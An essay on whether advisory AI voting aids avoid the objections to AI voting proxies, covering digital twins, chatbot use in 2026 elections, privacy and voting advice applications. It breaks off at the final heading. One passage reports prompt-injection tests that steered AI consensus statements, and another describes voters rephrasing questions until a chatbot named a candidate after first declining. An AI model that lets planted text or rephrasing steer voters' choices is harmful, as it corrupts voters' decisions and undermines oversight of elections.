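# Do advisory-only AI voting aids avoid the objections to AI voting proxies?

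## What are advisory voting aids, and how do they differ from AI proxies?

An advisory voting aid is an AI tool that helps a citizen with her ballot but leaves her to decide and cast her vote. It may answer a question about a candidate, summarize a ballot measure, or even recommend how to vote. An AI voting proxy casts the vote for her, without her deciding how to vote. So far, proxies for public elections exist only as proposals and experiments, while millions of Americans consulted a chatbot about the November 2026 midterm elections.

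An obvious reply to objections to AI voting proxies is to keep the software but let the citizen cast the vote herself. Whether that reply works depends on how much of the decision she still makes. Some tools called advisory leave her nearly the whole decision, while others only let her confirm the software's choice.

### The AI proxy

Much of the work on AI proxies starts from a 2018 TED talk in which the physicist César Hidalgo proposed what he calls augmented democracy. He wanted to address the workload of direct democracy. The 114th US Congress considered more than 6,000 bills in the House and more than 3,000 in the Senate, and no citizen has time to vote on all of them. Hidalgo proposed that each citizen train a "digital twin", a software agent that learns her views from data she provides, such as her reading habits, social media and psychological tests. She would choose the twin's prediction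 algorithm from an open marketplace. The twin would then vote on every bill, either on autopilot, after asking her about each decision, or with some level of supervision in between. Hidalgo wanted to start with unofficial, non-binding trials. *Augmented Democracy*, his published answers to common questions, also says that a twin could either inform a person's decision or make it for her.

Language models made it possible to test the twin. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) used data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election, during which 267 volunteers on a website chose between pairs of policies drawn from a pool of 67, all from the two main candidates' programmes. The study trained six models on half of the volunteers and had them predict the other half's choices from demographic details and political leaning. The best model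 was right 76.7 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. All six did worse on conservatives than on liberals, and worse on people without a college education, and the paper concluded that language models were not ready for deployment in such a system. *Generative AI Voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024) found that simulated voters matched real ones 82.3 percent of the time on the two-way choice in US national elections, but only 5.2 percent of the time on a real city budgeting ballot with many projects. Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems, and the drop in accuracy on the longer ballot is probably the more useful finding. The most recent experiment, *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), tested how people feel about being represented.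 It gave 746 people an agent that interviewed them and then spoke for them in a discussion about dividing an AI safety budget. Participants preferred this to giving their views to a single AI model that wrote the policy alone, but most would rather have taken part themselves.

### From answering a question to casting the vote

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, a doctoral thesis (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), describes digital twins as "assistants or intermediaries". Those are different roles, with several others between them. An invented voter, Marta, and an invented ballot measure, Measure 12, can illustrate the differences. Marta rents a flat in a building from 1998. Her city is voting on Measure 12, which would cap yearly rent increases at 3 percent in buildings more than fifteen years old. She wants long-time tenants to be able to stay where they are. She also wants the city to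 build more housing, and a neighbour has told her that rent caps discourage builders.

1. Answering factual questions. Marta asks whether the cap would cover her building, and the tool answers that it would. She still has to find out what else the measure does, weigh it, and vote.
2. Summarizing the measure. The tool boils forty pages of legal text down to half a page: what changes, who pays, what each campaign claims. Marta does all the judging, though she judges from a text whose emphasis she did not choose.
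3. Ranking options by match. The tool asks her ten questions about housing and shows that a yes vote fits seven of her answers and a no vote three. Voting advice applications (VAAs), websites that compare a user's policy answers with the positions of parties or candidates, work on this principle. Marta decides whether the ten questions were the right ones and what to do with the score.
4. Flagging a mismatch. Marta has made up her mind to vote no and enters that in the tool. A warning appears: she had said that long-time tenants should be able to stay, and a no vote seems to conflict with that. She can change her vote, revise what she said about tenants, or dismiss the warning because new housing matters more to her.
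5. Recommending a vote. The tool tells her to vote yes and gives its reasons. She has to accept or reject the advice, find Measure 12 on her ballot, and mark it.
6. Pre-filling a ballot for confirmation. Marta opens her ballot and finds yes already marked on Measure 12, along with a choice in every other contest. She can change any of the marks. If she changes none, all she does is submit.
7. Voting unless she objects. On Monday the tool sends her a notice that it will vote yes on Friday. She can stop it. If she is ill that week or never opens the message, the vote counts anyway.
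8. Voting outright. The tool votes yes. Marta chose the tool at some point and told it her views, and she can correct it or get rid of it later. On Measure 12 itself she does nothing.

The order reflects how much of the work of deciding and voting passes from Marta to the software, not how much the software influences her. A slanted summary could change her mind where a blunt recommendation would only annoy her, and the mismatch flag, though usually off, appears just when she is about to vote differently. The steps also vary in size. With two options, a ranking that scores yes at seven and no at three is almost a recommendation, but a ranking of the 61 candidates in California's 2026 primary for governor would have left a voter much more to think about.

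### Where advice ends

A tool that pre-fills a citizen's ballot is still an advisory aid, but one that votes unless the citizen objects is a proxy. With a pre-filled ballot, no vote of Marta's counts until she does something. If her silence is enough, a vote she never knew about can count, even if the tool sent her a notice.

Some platforms already let agents act for people unless they object, although these platforms handle opinions, not ballots. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where each user has an agent that joins debates on a timer. Without asking her, the agent writes an opinion from its stored notes about her and ranks the statements that other agents propose. A weekly email shows her one of the agent's recent actions, the one a language model judges most likely to misrepresent her, and she can edit or withdraw it. Users need not know about most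 of the debates their agents join. Acting without asking may make opinions more alike. Opinions that agents wrote on their own had an average similarity of 0.745, where 1 is the maximum, compared with 0.649 for opinions that followed an interview on the topic. There were only 33 opinions of the interviewed kind, so the comparison is weak evidence. YouCongress also leaves it to the person represented to object. According to *Tackling Moloch*, a post on the forum LessWrong, people with a digital twin there can log in to change or delete its content, or switch the twin off.

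Proposals for proxies often mix the two designs, with the AI deciding some items and consulting the voter on others. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from the book *Rewiring Democracy*, describes an AI that need not consult a voter when her past behaviour makes her position clear, but asks her when it is unsure. Such a proxy might vote on a parks bond without consulting Marta, but ask her about Measure 12, where two things she wants conflict. Lavi's *One Person, One Bot* (2025) describes a system in which every citizen has an agent that votes on every piece of legislation, and the owner decides how much freedom it has and when to step in herself. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) applies the same idea to company votes. Each of these systems is a proxy on the votes its owner does not decide.

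The pre-filled ballot is the disputed case because it passes one test for advice and may fail another. It passes if the test is whether the citizen must act for the vote to be cast. Marta sees every mark, can freely change any of them, and must submit the ballot herself. On this view, the marks are recommendations that appear on the ballot itself.

But the definition of an advisory aid also requires the citizen to decide, and submitting a ballot is weak evidence that she did. Marta presses the same button whether she read Measure 12, thought about her neighbour's point and agreed with the pre-filled yes, or just scrolled to the bottom. If the aid only recommends votes, she at least has to make each mark herself. With a pre-filled ballot, she can confirm thirty votes with one press, and she has to do more only if she disagrees.

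That argument is weaker than it seems, because a voter can copy recommendations from her phone onto a paper ballot with no more thought than it takes to press "submit". Many voters did something similar with party slates long before chatbots. A pre-filled ballot is formally advisory, but whether it is advisory in practice depends on how much thought voters give it before they confirm. The same doubt applies, less strongly, to recommendations. Hidalgo's twin shows how little the designs differ in software. When set to ask every time, it prepares a vote and waits for its owner's approval, much like a pre-filled ballot, but it becomes a proxy when set to autopilot.

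### The tools voters had in 2026

General chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the aids most readily available to most people, and they do not stay at one step of the list. Their makers train them to avoid taking sides, but a more pointed follow-up question often gets around this training. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026) describes how Mia Taylor, a Los Angeles voter, photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for. Claude declined. When she then asked for links to respected progressive groups and for strategic options, it gave her voter guides, then descriptions of each race, and finally advice to vote for Karen Bass rather than Nithya Raman for mayor. Another voter, in Georgia, got ChatGPT to name a candidate by asking it to judge from the candidates' voting records which was the most libertarian.

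ChatGPT stated this limit more explicitly to a voter in West Virginia. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) quotes its reply that it shouldn't tell him how to vote but could investigate candidates on criteria he chose, which is a conversational form of ranking by match. These are only a few anecdotes, but they suggest that whether a chatbot just gives information or also makes a recommendation depends a lot on the user's phrasing. In all of them the voter still filled in the ballot. One Maryland man told The New York Times, in an article The Philadelphia Inquirer republished, that his research had taken about an hour, compared with perhaps twenty hours the time before, and that he had checked some of the links.

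Testers disagree about how reliable chatbots are even on plain factual questions. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports no factual errors in 402 responses to common voter questions, which were put to ChatGPT and Google's AI search in January and February. However, ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9 percent of its answers about governor's races. In October, Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots and AI search tools and judged 13.9 percent of answers about voting logistics outdated or inaccurate, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). The choice of chatbots explains only part of the gap. Claude got about one in three voting questions wrong and Copilot one in four, but ChatGPT, which both groups tested, still got about one in ten wrong. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that the testers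 had partly used a programming interface that may lack some of Claude's safeguards. The group replied that its own check against the web version gave comparable results.

Purpose-built tools have a narrower job. The nonprofit VoteMate (2026) announced a partnership with the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia in May. Its free assistant answers questions about the races on a voter's ballot and explains ballot measures in plain language, so it would give Marta a factual answer and a summary. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* lists Congress.gov and ballot data from the organization Democracy Works among the assistant's sources, and describes a planned trial comparing VoteMate with the other sources voters use. Vote Smart, a nonprofit that collects candidates' records and positions, also has a chatbot.

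CivicChats deals with ballot measures. The University of Chicago's *Could AI help us be more thoughtful voters?* describes three modes: one answers questions evenhandedly, one argues against whatever position the user holds, and one asks what values lie behind the user's reaction and what it would take to change their view. Users can record a yes, a no or "undecided" and update it later. If Marta leaned towards no, the arguing mode would make the case for the cap, and if she switched to yes, it would presumably make the case against it. That could influence her a great deal while still leaving the decision to her, so CivicChats fits awkwardly into the list of designs. Its makers are running a user study and do not yet claim that it improves anyone's reasoning.

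### How many voters use them

About half of American adults use AI chatbots, but far fewer use them for elections, and fewer still for choosing a candidate. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) reports a survey of 5,273 adults from October 12 to 18, in which 8 percent said they were using chatbots to find information about the 2026 elections. Of that 8 percent, 76 percent wanted to know where candidates stood on the issues, and 40 percent wanted suggestions for how to vote. That means about 3 percent of adults were asking a chatbot for help deciding how to vote. The 40 percent figure is based on only about four hundred people, and the survey closed two weeks before election day, so it missed anyone who first asked a chatbot after that.

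Other surveys give higher numbers because their questions were broader. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports a May poll of 1,892 registered voters in which 15 percent called themselves very or somewhat likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. These voters were predicting their own behaviour, and the question was about learning about candidates rather than deciding how to vote. The figure was 21 percent among voters under 35 and 9 percent among those still undecided in the congressional race, who have the most use for advice. A survey by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, known here only through Mediafax's *Alegătorii din SUA apelează tot mai des la inteligența artificială*, put AI use connected with politics, elections or voting at 20 percent, while 1 percent said they trusted chatbots' answers to political questions.

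None of these figures include people who see an AI summary without looking for one. In the Caucus AI poll, 62 percent expected to use Google Search to learn about candidates, and States United cites a finding that 60 percent of adults read the AI summaries above their search results. Nobody has established how many election searches produce an AI summary.

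## What are the objections to AI proxies, and what does each depend on?

Critics make at least eight objections to AI proxies, and having the citizen cast the vote herself answers some of them much better than others. If Marta used an AI proxy to vote on Measure 12, the proxy would work out whether yes or no is the better vote for her and then mark the ballot. A company would probably build and run the software, decide what it reads, and look after its records. Marking the ballot herself changes only one of these jobs, so the AI would still work out her vote and the company would still run the software.

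### Who casts the vote

The most basic objection is that a proxy's vote is not the citizen's own act. A citizen's vote helps authorize a law because she decided to give it. With a proxy, Marta decides nothing about Measure 12, so the proxy's yes authorizes nothing on her behalf, even if she would have voted yes. A commentary in The Fulcrum makes a legal version of this argument. Its author interprets the US Constitution as prohibiting officials from counting any vote that a human did not explicitly cast.

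Supporters of proxies can reply that people often act through agents. A British voter can appoint another person to vote in her place, and the vote still counts as hers. Marta likewise chose her proxy, told it her views, and can dismiss it. The disagreement is over whether appointing an agent once is enough to cover all the votes that follow, or whether every vote needs its own decision. Anyone who thinks every vote needs its own decision should be satisfied if Marta reads about Measure 12, makes up her mind and marks the ballot. They may be less satisfied if she only approves what the software chose, though a human has still cast the vote.

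Another objection is that nobody answers for a proxy's vote. A politician who votes badly can lose her seat, but when a proxy votes badly, Marta did not make the decision, the company did not have a vote, and software cannot take responsibility. This objection would also apply to ordinary voters, who do not answer to anyone for their votes because the ballot is secret. A better version is that someone should be able to find the mistake and correct it. If Marta confirms the vote, she is responsible for it, but she may be unable to find out why the software recommended yes unless whoever runs it cooperates. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, the political scientist David Altman (2026) asks whom to hold accountable when an important campaign argument comes from an AI, and the same question arises about advice that a voter follows.

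### Who forms the judgement

A proxy votes on a prediction of what the citizen wants, and some predictions will be wrong. In a yes-or-no contest, a wrong prediction moves her vote to the other side, which shifts the margin by two. If the errors are more common for some groups, those groups have less say, even though each member formally has one vote. The Brazilian experiment found gaps in accuracy between groups, and so did *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), where accuracy tended to be higher for people with moderate political views. People with unusual views are probably harmed most by predictions based on typical ones.

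A model can get the overall result right and still misrepresent many voters. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) separates individual fidelity (whether a simulated vote matches the real person's) from aggregate accuracy (whether the simulated totals match the real ones). Suppose 60 of 100 voters want yes and 40 want no. A model that gets 20 people wrong on each side still produces a result of 60 to 40, but misrepresents 40 people.

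How much an AI's errors damage the outcome also depends on the voting rule. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) tested what happens when AI votes for people who would otherwise abstain. The methods it calls fair withstood the AI's errors better than the standard majoritarian method did. The paper still calls participation irreplaceable, and a robust result does little for a voter whose own vote went the wrong way.

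A prediction of a citizen's views may go out of date, even if it was perfect when it was made. A proxy works from what she has said or done before, but people change their views when they hear arguments, and someone who does not have to decide has less reason to listen to any. Her proxy may therefore keep voting for views she would have dropped had she heard the arguments. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, think the software could solve part of this problem by continuing to ask her. But they also value the change that comes from dealing with people who disagree, which more questions from a machine do not provide. Marta, for example, has doubts about the rent cap because she talked to a neighbour.

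On Habermolt, the website where agents debate for their users, the agents take over most of the exchange that might have changed a user's mind, as Low and colleagues acknowledge. When a user corrects an opinion, the platform has no way to distinguish an agent's misrepresentation from a change of mind. The correction may update her profile, but it does not alter what her agent has already contributed to similar debates. An advisory aid could cause a milder version of this problem by comparing a user's vote this year with the answers she gave last year.

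Finally, a citizen with a proxy loses practice at political judgement, and if that is a skill people keep up by using it, it should decline. Gudiño-Rosero calls this political deskilling and warns that citizens who trust their twins may stop caring what they are voting for, but has not measured the effect. Those citizens would presumably also get worse at noticing when the twin is wrong. The loss depends on what people would have done without a proxy, because someone who would have left Measure 12 blank gives up very little practice. For someone who would have thought about it, a tool that answers her questions leaves much more of the thinking to her than one that recommends a vote.

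### Who runs the system

The steering objection is that whoever controls a proxy, or the text it reads, can change votes without the voters knowing. The company could do this by adjusting the model. An outsider could use prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text the model reads. Gudiño-Rosero tested prompt injection on models that read a group's opinions and wrote a consensus statement. Attacks in favour of a proposal turned 79.2 percent of originally ambiguous statements into agreement, and 58 percent of those that had expressed disagreement. On one small model, a combination of defences reduced the share of altered statements from 57.9 to 20.2 percent. These rates do not carry over to a current chatbot, because most of the models were small and writing a consensus statement is not voting. The higher success rate on ambiguous statements is still worrying, because voters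 are least likely to notice tampering on close questions.

A voter who takes an AI's advice but casts the vote herself would still not be well protected against proposals worded to sway the AI. *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It* describes a personal agent that only gave advice on shareholder votes, and it changed its recommendation when its maker gave it a reworded proposal.

Gudiño-Rosero sees some protection in competition, since people can switch to another provider. But Marta will switch only if she notices the steering, and Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, gives reasons to doubt that anyone else will look for it. Public bodies that buy AI tools for public deliberation routinely waive their rights to audit them or use those rights poorly, and there is no established international standard for certifying such tools.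 A citizen who picks her own chatbot is probably worse off, because she has no right to audit it.

Lavi regards power as the most pressing worry about giving every citizen a proxy, because a central organizer would have to set up the system and then hand power over to everyone else. Advisory aids avoid this problem, since Marta can ask a chatbot about Measure 12 without anyone setting up a national system first.

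The objection about repeated errors depends on many citizens relying on the same model. One mistake about Measure 12 can then push all their votes in the same direction, whether the citizens or the AI mark the ballots.

### Secrecy and stored political views

A secret ballot protects voters from coercion and bribery. Since nobody can check how Marta voted, an employer cannot punish her for voting yes, and a landlord who pays her to vote no cannot tell whether she did. An AI proxy weakens both protections. Because the software casts her vote, anyone who runs it, hacks it or gets its records through a court may find out how she voted. A careful design might hide the votes from the company running the proxy. But Marta would still want proof that the proxy had voted as she wished, and it is hard to give her proof that she could not also show to a vote buyer.

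Lavi, who favours proxies, replies that elections could manage the risk with cybersecurity, as armies and financial institutions do when they use computers for their most sensitive work. Lavi also argues that people care less about political privacy than they used to, and that if power were widely distributed, they might no longer need anonymity to protect them from antidemocratic regimes.

Neither reply is very convincing. Banks can undo fraud because they record who made each payment, but an election has to break the link between voter and vote. People who post their politics online choose what to post, and their openness doesn't justify exposing a voter whose boss disagrees with her. Gudiño-Rosero also considers a less hopeful future than Lavi's, in which a government becomes authoritarian and turns a system built to represent citizens into a way to monitor or control them. The records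 people gave to an earlier government they trusted would still exist.

An advisory aid keeps the ballot secret in the strict sense, because it never touches the ballot. Marta can tell it that she will vote yes and then vote no, so its records cannot prove to a buyer how she voted. (A tool that pre-fills ballots is an exception. If it can see the version she submits, it knows her vote as surely as a proxy would.)

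But those records may reveal more about her than the ballot does. The ballot would show only a yes on Measure 12. Her conversation with the aid shows that she rents, that she cares about long-time tenants, that her neighbour's point about builders has given her doubts, and which way she is leaning a week before the election. A campaign trying to change her mind would find the conversation much more useful than the ballot. An employer or partner could also learn her politics from it without proof of how she voted.

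If the model ran on Marta's own phone, the company would not have the conversation, so its staff could not read it, hackers who broke into its servers would not find it, and a court could not order the company to hand it over. But anyone who can unlock the phone could still read it, and an automatic backup might send a copy to the cloud. If the tool looks up recent news about Measure 12, its searches also reveal something about her interests. Running the model on her phone would not reduce any slant in its answers.

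Deleting the conversation after the vote limits how long anyone can misuse it. But deletion does not remove copies that others have already made or undo any training that used the conversation, and Marta has to trust the company's claim that it happened. Deletion also means the tool cannot warn her next year that a vote conflicts with her earlier answers. And if the tool nudged thousands of voters towards yes, investigators would have much less evidence without those conversations.

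The company could also collect less information. Gudiño-Rosero points out that limited demographic information was enough for useful predictions of a group's overall preferences. That does not help Marta much, because she needs the tool to be right about her, not about renters on average. But long profiles may be less useful than they look. On Habermolt, agents with longer profiles of their users did not write more distinctive opinions, although users with long profiles may be a more uniform group. Gudiño-Rosero also suggests modelling politicians from their public records instead of modelling citizens, which suits advisory aids better. Marta could then ask how a candidate has voted on housing without first describing herself, although her question would still reveal a little about her.

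### Keeping language models out of formal decisions

Lazar and Manuali give the most systematic argument against using language models in the vote itself. They judge the models against six benefits of democracy: it treats citizens as equals, lets them authorize those who hold power, gives them a chance to take part in political life, gives losers a reason to accept defeat, lets people change their preferences by dealing with one another, and draws on what many different people know.

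Lazar and Manuali argue that democracy's main task is to let people with conflicting interests and values live together. They think a procedure for settling those conflicts has to be fair, simple, secure, transparent and open to challenge. Majority voting with protection for minorities meets those conditions, but language models don't, because nobody can fully inspect how they reach an answer or guarantee that no one has tampered with it. Lazar and Manuali therefore want to keep language models well away from formal decisions. They concede that politicians often represent voters badly and that an experiment with AI representatives would be worth running, but conclude that on first principles using them seems a bad idea.

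The transparency objection is stronger against some uses of AI than others. It applies most clearly when a model reads everyone's opinions and announces the winning policy, because the losers cannot check the result. If everyone has a proxy instead, officials can count the proxies' votes by simple majority, and anyone can check the count. The losers could still suspect that the proxies misread people or that someone tampered with them, but that is a complaint about how the votes were formed, and human voters' reasons can't be inspected either. The objections about participation and about changing one's mind do not have this weakness and are probably the stronger part of the case against proxies.

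Lazar and Manuali are more hopeful about the informal public sphere, meaning the unstructured discussion in which citizens learn about politics, argue, and hold leaders to account. They thought language models could help people there find information, translate or simplify it, and filter what they see online. They did not consider the models of the time trustworthy enough for this, but expected that developers could train and test them for it. Sætra and colleagues (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, had already urged developers to use AI to promote understanding and deliberation, even though it might excel at aggregating preferences. Lazar writes that AI agents may both cause and remedy democracy's problems, but that democracies cannot depend on these agents.

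Most advisory aids belong to the informal sphere. Marta's questions to a chatbot are similar to her talk with her neighbour, while a pre-filled ballot is on the border with the formal vote. But whether a tool is formal or informal doesn't determine how much it influences the result. A chatbot that millions consult before an election could easily change more votes than a small trial of official proxies.

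### The case for personal proxies

Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders take a more favourable view in a book excerpt published by AI Frontiers. They argue that very little information passes between citizens and their representatives. A voter picks one candidate who stands for a whole package of policies, and perhaps says yes or no to a few ballot measures. A popular idea can fail because the measure's wording is slightly off, and its supporters may wait years for another chance. A proxy that knew Marta's views could vote on hundreds of questions and choose among several versions of the rent cap. If everyone had equal access to one, people who now vote less often, such as the less affluent, would have a more equal say. Schneier and Sanders think using an AI proxy is less alien than it sounds, because people in complex societies already leave most important decisions to institutions they cannot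 see into.

They also take the objections seriously. A proxy could guess Marta's answer to a new question and check it with her, so that the software learns when to consult her and she learns how far to trust it. Each voter could decide how often to be consulted. Their deepest worry is that voters, who form political preferences through education, discussion and debate, may lose any convictions of their own if they start to believe an AI's version of those preferences.

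The two positions are therefore closer than they first appear. Schneier and Sanders call letting an AI cast the vote far more speculative than letting it advise, and for now they want to increase people's engagement. The two sides disagree mainly about what a vote is for. If its main purpose is to tell the government what Marta wants, an accurate proxy might do that better than she can. But even a perfectly accurate proxy loses something if part of the vote's value is that she takes part and might change her mind. The hope for equality also depends on more than equal access, because a proxy that predicts some groups less accurately gives them a worse vote.

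### What confirmation should achieve

If the objections depend on these different jobs, confirmation should best address objections to who casts the vote, do less to address objections to who forms the judgement, and do little to address objections to who runs the system. The table sets out this prediction and splits secrecy in two, because the ballot and the stored conversation raise different problems.

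| Objection | Depends mainly on | Expected effect of confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| The vote is not her own act | Who casts the vote | Large |
| Others can find out how she voted | Who casts the vote | Large, unless the tool sees the submitted ballot |
| Nobody answers for the vote | Who casts the vote and who runs the system | Partial: she is responsible but may be unable to trace a mistake |
| The model mispredicts her | Who forms the judgement | Partial: removes the errors she catches |
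| Her views are frozen | Who forms the judgement | Partial: gives her a chance to reconsider |
| She loses practice in judging | Who forms the judgement | Partial: depends on how much she thinks first |
| Someone steers the system | Who runs the system | Small |
| One error affects many voters | Who runs the system | Small |
| Someone stores her political views | Who runs the system | None |

Requiring a voter to confirm each recommendation reduces misprediction only to the extent that she catches the tool's errors. If the tool is wrong on a share *e* of her votes and she catches a share *c* of those errors, then *e*(1 − *c*) of her votes are still wrong, assuming she never overrules a correct recommendation. For example, if the tool is wrong on 10 percent of a thirty-item ballot, it gets three votes wrong. If she catches one, two wrong votes remain, and if she catches none, all three do.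 People whom the model predicts badly have more errors to catch, so they have more work to do.

Evidence about how people treat recommendations could show that the prediction is wrong in either direction. If voters reliably catch bad advice, confirmation would address the objection about judgement better than expected. It would also limit steering, since voters would reject planted advice as well as honest mistakes. If voters approve nearly everything, confirmation would do less than expected even to make the vote their own act, because they would be casting votes without deciding them. Gudiño-Rosero argues that human involvement should go beyond a final approval step. Habermolt is a discouraging precedent, since only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the platform and had submitted an opinion ever revised one. But those users could ignore their agents entirely, while a voter with an advisory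 aid must act before her vote counts.

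## Do voting advice applications change how people vote, or whether they vote?

Voting advice applications (VAAs) shift a few percent of their users, and a somewhat larger share of undecided users, towards the party the application ranks first for them. They do not seem to increase turnout. These websites are a good test of whether voters simply accept what a tool recommends, because millions of people use them in real elections and researchers have run large randomized experiments on them.

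### How a VAA ranks the parties

A voting advice application (VAA) shows the user a list of policy statements, usually a few dozen, and asks how far she agrees with each. The parties' positions on the same statements may come from the parties themselves, from experts or from votes in parliament. The software converts all the answers into numbers and measures how close the parties' positions are to the user's. smartvote, a Swiss VAA that ranks individual candidates, scores yes as 100, "rather yes" as 75, "rather no" as 25 and no as 0, according to its official method description (*Methodenbeschreibung*, 2026). It then adds up the gaps between the user's answers and the candidate's to get a total called the city-block distance. euandi2021's *Calculating the nearest political party* describes the same method for parties, with 35 statements and a neutral answer worth 50.

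Suppose Marta's city is also electing a council. Two parties are running, and a VAA asks three questions.

| Question | Marta | Tenants' Party | Builders' Party | Gap to Tenants' | Gap to Builders' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap rent increases? | Yes (100) | Yes (100) | Rather yes (75) | 0 | 25 |
| Allow taller apartment blocks? | Rather yes (75) | No (0) | Yes (100) | 75 | 25 |
| Raise parking fees? | Rather no (25) | Rather no (25) | Rather yes (75) | 0 | 50 |
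| Total | | | | 75 | 100 |

The largest possible total distance is 300 points. The Tenants' Party is 75 points away from Marta, a quarter of the maximum, so its match is 75 percent. The Builders' Party is 100 points away, a third of the maximum, so its match is 67 percent and it comes second.

Marta can also tell the tool which questions matter most to her. On smartvote an important question counts double and an unimportant one counts half. Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, run by the Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb), also doubles the questions a user marks and drops the ones she skips, according to bpb's *Rechenmodell* (2022). If *u* is Marta's answer to a question, *p* is the party's answer and *w* is the weight, then the weighted match is

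match = 100 − (Σ *w*|*u* − *p*|) / (Σ *w*)

where Σ means adding up over all the questions. If Marta marks taller apartment blocks as important, the Tenants' Party falls to 62.5 percent, the Builders' Party rises to about 69 percent, and first place changes hands.

The choice of formula can also change the winner. Until 2025, smartvote used Euclidean distance, the length of a straight line between two points, according to its *Voting recommendation*. This method squares each gap before adding them up, so one large disagreement lowers a party's score more than several small ones. On Marta's original answers, without weights, it would put the Builders' Party ahead by 65 percent to 57. The Dutch StemWijzer counts matching answers, according to *Recommender Systems for Democracy* (2025), and would put the Tenants' Party ahead by two matches to none. None of these methods is wrong, but they differ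 in whether they penalize a party more for differing from Marta a lot on one question or less on all three.

*The design effects of voting advice applications* recalculated the advice for real StemWijzer users and found that it also depended strongly on the method. In *Hidden Distances*, Knudsen and Høst-Madsen (2026) kept the formula and varied only the distance between "strongly agree" and "agree", which was enough to change the recommendations of a popular Danish VAA. The selection of questions also matters, and candidates can misreport their positions to improve their ranking, as *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) points out. A VAA's builders therefore influence its advice even if they don't want to favour anyone. Even a perfect match may not be the right vote for Marta, who might care more about a party's competence than about parking fees.

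### How many voters use them

More than half of voters used a voting advice application before recent national elections in the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway and Sweden, according to survey estimates collected by Germann, Cioroianu and colleagues in *Do Voting Advice Applications Have Lasting Causal Effects?* The share was about a third in Belgium, Finland and Iceland, a fifth in Germany, Switzerland, Australia and New Zealand, and a tenth in Canada and Greece. Some of these surveys are old, and the latest German one is from 2013. Even a tenth is well above the roughly 3 percent of American adults who were asking a chatbot for voting suggestions in October 2026.

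The operators' figures are more recent, but they count uses, and one person can use a VAA several times. Wahl-O-Mat had 26 million uses before Germany's 2025 federal election, up from 21.3 million in 2021, according to bpb's *Wahl-O-Mat zur Bundestagswahl 2025 übertrifft bisherigen Nutzungsrekord deutlich* (2025). It passed 1 million uses before the 2026 state election in Saxony-Anhalt, compared with about 488,000 ten years earlier, according to bpb's *Wahl-O-Mat zur Landtagswahl in Sachsen-Anhalt erreicht 1 Million Nutzungen* (2026). In the Netherlands, people completed StemWijzer more than 8 million times before the October 2025 election, according to the annual report of its operator, ProDemos, *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026), down from 9.1 million in 2023, according to ProDemos' *StemWijzer voor de Tweede Kamerverkiezing gelanceerd* (2025).

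### Why users vote more often than non-users

People who use voting advice applications (VAAs) are more likely to vote, and more likely to change their vote, than people who don't. *Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Voting Advice Applications* (Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz, 2021) combined 55 estimates from 22 studies, with 73,673 participants in 9 countries. The odds ratio was 1.87 for turnout (95 percent confidence interval 1.50 to 2.33) and 1.44 for changing one's vote (1.16 to 1.78). If 70 percent of non-users vote, an odds ratio of 1.87 means that about 81 percent of users do. If 18 percent of non-users change their vote, a ratio of 1.44 means that about 24 percent of users do.

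But a gap like this could appear even if VAAs had no effect, because people who are interested in politics are more likely both to use a VAA and to vote. In a hypothetical group of 100 citizens, 50 follow politics closely, and 90 percent of them vote. Half of the other 50 vote. If 40 of the close followers and 10 of the others use a VAA, turnout will be 82 percent among users and 58 percent among non-users, even though the VAA changed nobody's behaviour. Researchers can adjust for age and education, but it is much harder to adjust for a sudden interest in this election that leads someone both to use a VAA and to vote.

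Randomized experiments avoid this problem because chance decides who gets the VAA or an invitation to use it. When Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz counted only experiments, the odds ratio fell to 1.24 for turnout (0.90 to 1.72) and 1.04 for vote choice (0.87 to 1.25), and neither was statistically distinguishable from no effect. But there were only five estimates for each outcome, and the range for turnout is wide. Its upper end would mean an increase from, for example, 70 to 80 percent.

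Switzerland allows a different kind of test because smartvote became available in different cantons at different times. *Do Voting Advice Applications Change Political Behavior?* (Benesch, Heim and colleagues, 2023) uses official results from 23 cantons between 1995 and 2018 to compare the change in turnout when a canton introduced smartvote with the change over the same period in cantons that did not. In surveys, turnout was 16.9 percentage points higher among smartvote users than among non-users, but the estimated effect of introducing smartvote on a canton's turnout was only 0.06 points and not statistically significant.

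This is good evidence that most of the 16.9-point gap comes from who uses smartvote, but it does not rule out a modest effect on users. Smartvote issued only about one recommendation for every six voters. If it raised turnout among users by five points, turnout in the whole canton would rise by less than one point, and the estimate's margin of error is more than one point either way.

Benesch and colleagues did find signs that smartvote changed how people filled in their ballots. Swiss voters can cross out names on a party's list and write in candidates from other parties. The share of votes cast for these written-in candidates rose by about 2.5 percentage points, although the statistical evidence was weak. No party gained or lost significantly overall. Some voters seem to have used the advice to choose individual candidates they would otherwise have overlooked.

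### The effect of being ranked first

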